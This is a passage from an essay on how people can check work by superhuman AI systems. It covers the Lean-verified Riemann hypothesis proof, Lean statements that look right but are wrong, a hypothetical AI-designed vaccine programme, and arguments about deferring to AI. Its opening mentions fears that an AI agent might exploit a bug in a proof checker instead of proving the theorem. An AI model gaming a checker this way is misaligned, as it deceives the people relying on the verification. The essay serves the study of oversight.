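The extra checkers were there in case the kernel had a bug. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked, but he wrote a new checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

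People therefore needed mathematical judgement mainly to check the statement. Even a short statement can be wrong, as the mathematician Kevin Buzzard showed a week earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard wrote a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, and only someone who knows both Lean and the theorem would notice the mistake.

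Longer statements are harder to check. Buzzard says that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

### What mathematicians came to understand

Mathematicians accepted the result long before they understood the proof. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divided the argument into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that lead from the estimate to the theorem. This showed readers where the difficulty was, but the estimate drew on several specialised areas of number theory.

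Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had a 265-page draft explanation, written with the help of three AI tools. The draft reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler hypotheses but does not prove any of them outright (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, released a shorter version of the formal proof, which passed the same kinds of check. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

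The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 2000. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute will not pay until mathematicians understand Anthropic's proof and broadly accept it. That rule is sensible for a prize meant to advance mathematics, but someone who only needs to know whether the hypothesis is true can rely on the proof now.

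A formal check can also mislead people who don't know what it covered, because they can only treat "checked in Lean" as a credential. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's best-known results did not correspond to the written proof.

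AI systems also helped people evaluate a proof that had no formal check. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours later, Vakil said several people had told him of problems they had found with the help of AI models. Mathematicians can usually examine a specific objection much faster than they can read 940 pages, which is how debate is supposed to help a judge.

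Most plans cannot be checked as completely as a proof in Lean. A formal proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, and mathematicians already accept the assumptions built into Lean. A plan for the real world also depends on assumptions about matters such as viruses, budgets and human behaviour, which someone has to check by measurement. Its goal is hard to state exactly, too. Experts agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but no vetted library defines a safe or fair public health programme.

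### Six claims in a vaccine programme

Suppose that a new respiratory virus is spreading in a country of 50 million people. An AI system designs a vaccine that works in a way no existing vaccine does, and a programme for giving it to 12 million people, starting with schoolchildren. These are six of the claims in the plan:

| Claim | What could settle it | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
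| School nurses can give the first doses in September. | Common knowledge: schools are open then. | Whether there are enough nurses |
| Two old studies that linked a similar ingredient to heart inflammation are not worth following up. | Interactional expertise: someone fluent in vaccine research may know whether specialists still take them seriously, and why. | Whether the specialists are right, and whether the new vaccine is similar enough |
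| Vaccinating children first will save more lives than vaccinating people over 70 first. | Comparison of rival systems: each predicts the results of both options separately, and the overseer asks why they differ. | Mistakes that all the systems share |
| In the first month, 60% of families will accept the invitation. | Track record: the system's earlier forecasts of attendance, and a trial in one district. | Whether other districts will behave in the same way |
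| The delivery schedule never sends a clinic more doses than it can store. | Formal check: software can test every delivery against every clinic's capacity. | Whether the recorded capacities are right |
| The vaccine will not cause an illness that appears 20 years later. | Nothing available before the decision | Almost everything |

Training the overseer in vaccine research would help most with the two old studies. It might also help with comparing rival systems, because an overseer who knows that vaccines differ in how well they stop people from passing on a virus could ask whether the systems disagree about that, and then request an experiment to measure it. Training would hardly help with the delivery schedule, and it could only show the overseer that nobody knows about illness in 20 years' time.

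The claims that are easiest to check are also those a superhuman system is least likely to get wrong. It will almost certainly know when schools are open, for example. An overseer who confirms five claims out of six may feel reassured, but those five are little evidence that the sixth is true.

Vaccinating people in stages could reveal some other risks. Suppose the vaccine causes a serious reaction within a month in one person in 100,000. A trial with 30,000 volunteers would have only a 26% chance of including a case, but vaccinating all 12 million people would cause about 120. If the programme paused after the first 300,000 people, there would be a 95% chance of at least one case among them. Doctors would still have to recognise the case as a reaction to the vaccine, and a pause of a few months would not reveal an illness that takes 20 years to develop.

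The plan also involves a value judgment that checking its facts can't settle. If vaccinating children first would save fewer lives but more years of life, someone has to decide which matters more. An overseer may be entitled to decide, or may have to refer the question to elected politicians, but first has to notice that the plan already depends on an answer.

### Is it reasonable to defer?

If an AI system is more likely to be right than the overseer, perhaps the overseer should accept its conclusions. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski, adapting Joseph Raz's work on political authority, argued that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons, not just add to them, when the person is more likely to reach the truth that way. On this view, overseers who weigh their own opinions against a better judge's will make more mistakes.

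Benjamin Lange argued against applying this view to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025). Lange accepts that some AI systems may count as authorities, but thinks people should treat their answers as one reason among others. AI systems are opaque and may give no sign when they are failing, and people who always defer may lose the skills they need to notice these failures.

In most cases the two views lead to the same action. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time on some kind of yes-or-no question and the overseer 60% of the time, their errors are independent, and they disagree. The system's answer has odds of 19 to 1 in its favour. The overseer's disagreement divides those odds by 1.5, which still leaves the system about 93% likely to be right. But if the overseer has just called the schools and learned that they will be closed, that is much stronger evidence than a general opinion.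 The overseer can use it under Lange's view, but not under a strict rule of replacing one's own reasons.

Andrea Ferrario of ETH Zurich and two co-authors went further in 2024, denying that AI systems can be experts at all. They argued that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that these systems lack, although a person who uses a system well may form part of a combined agent that has them. People can still rely on a system that lacks expertise, as they rely on thermometers. But if Ferrario and colleagues are right, overseers should base their reliance on the system's record of accuracy, and should not assume that it understands the subject well enough to recognize an unusual case.

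Mathematicians did not have to defer to Claude about the Riemann hypothesis, because they relied on programs that they could test separately and that would have rejected a bad proof whoever had written it. An overseer can check the vaccine programme's delivery schedule in the same way, but has no equivalent check for the claim about illness in 20 years' time.

Whether to defer on that claim depends on the alternatives as well as the system's reliability. Suppose the new vaccine would prevent 9,000 deaths, while a conventional vaccine with a long safety record would prevent 7,000. But the new vaccine might cause a delayed illness that would kill 50,000 people. Since it would otherwise prevent 2,000 more deaths, it is the better choice on average only if the chance of that illness is below 2,000 ÷ 50,000, or 4%.

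A system that was wrong about such claims 5% of the time might be far more reliable than any human expert, but the overseer should still choose the conventional vaccine. The system may give an estimate of only 1% for the chance, but the overseer cannot check that figure either.
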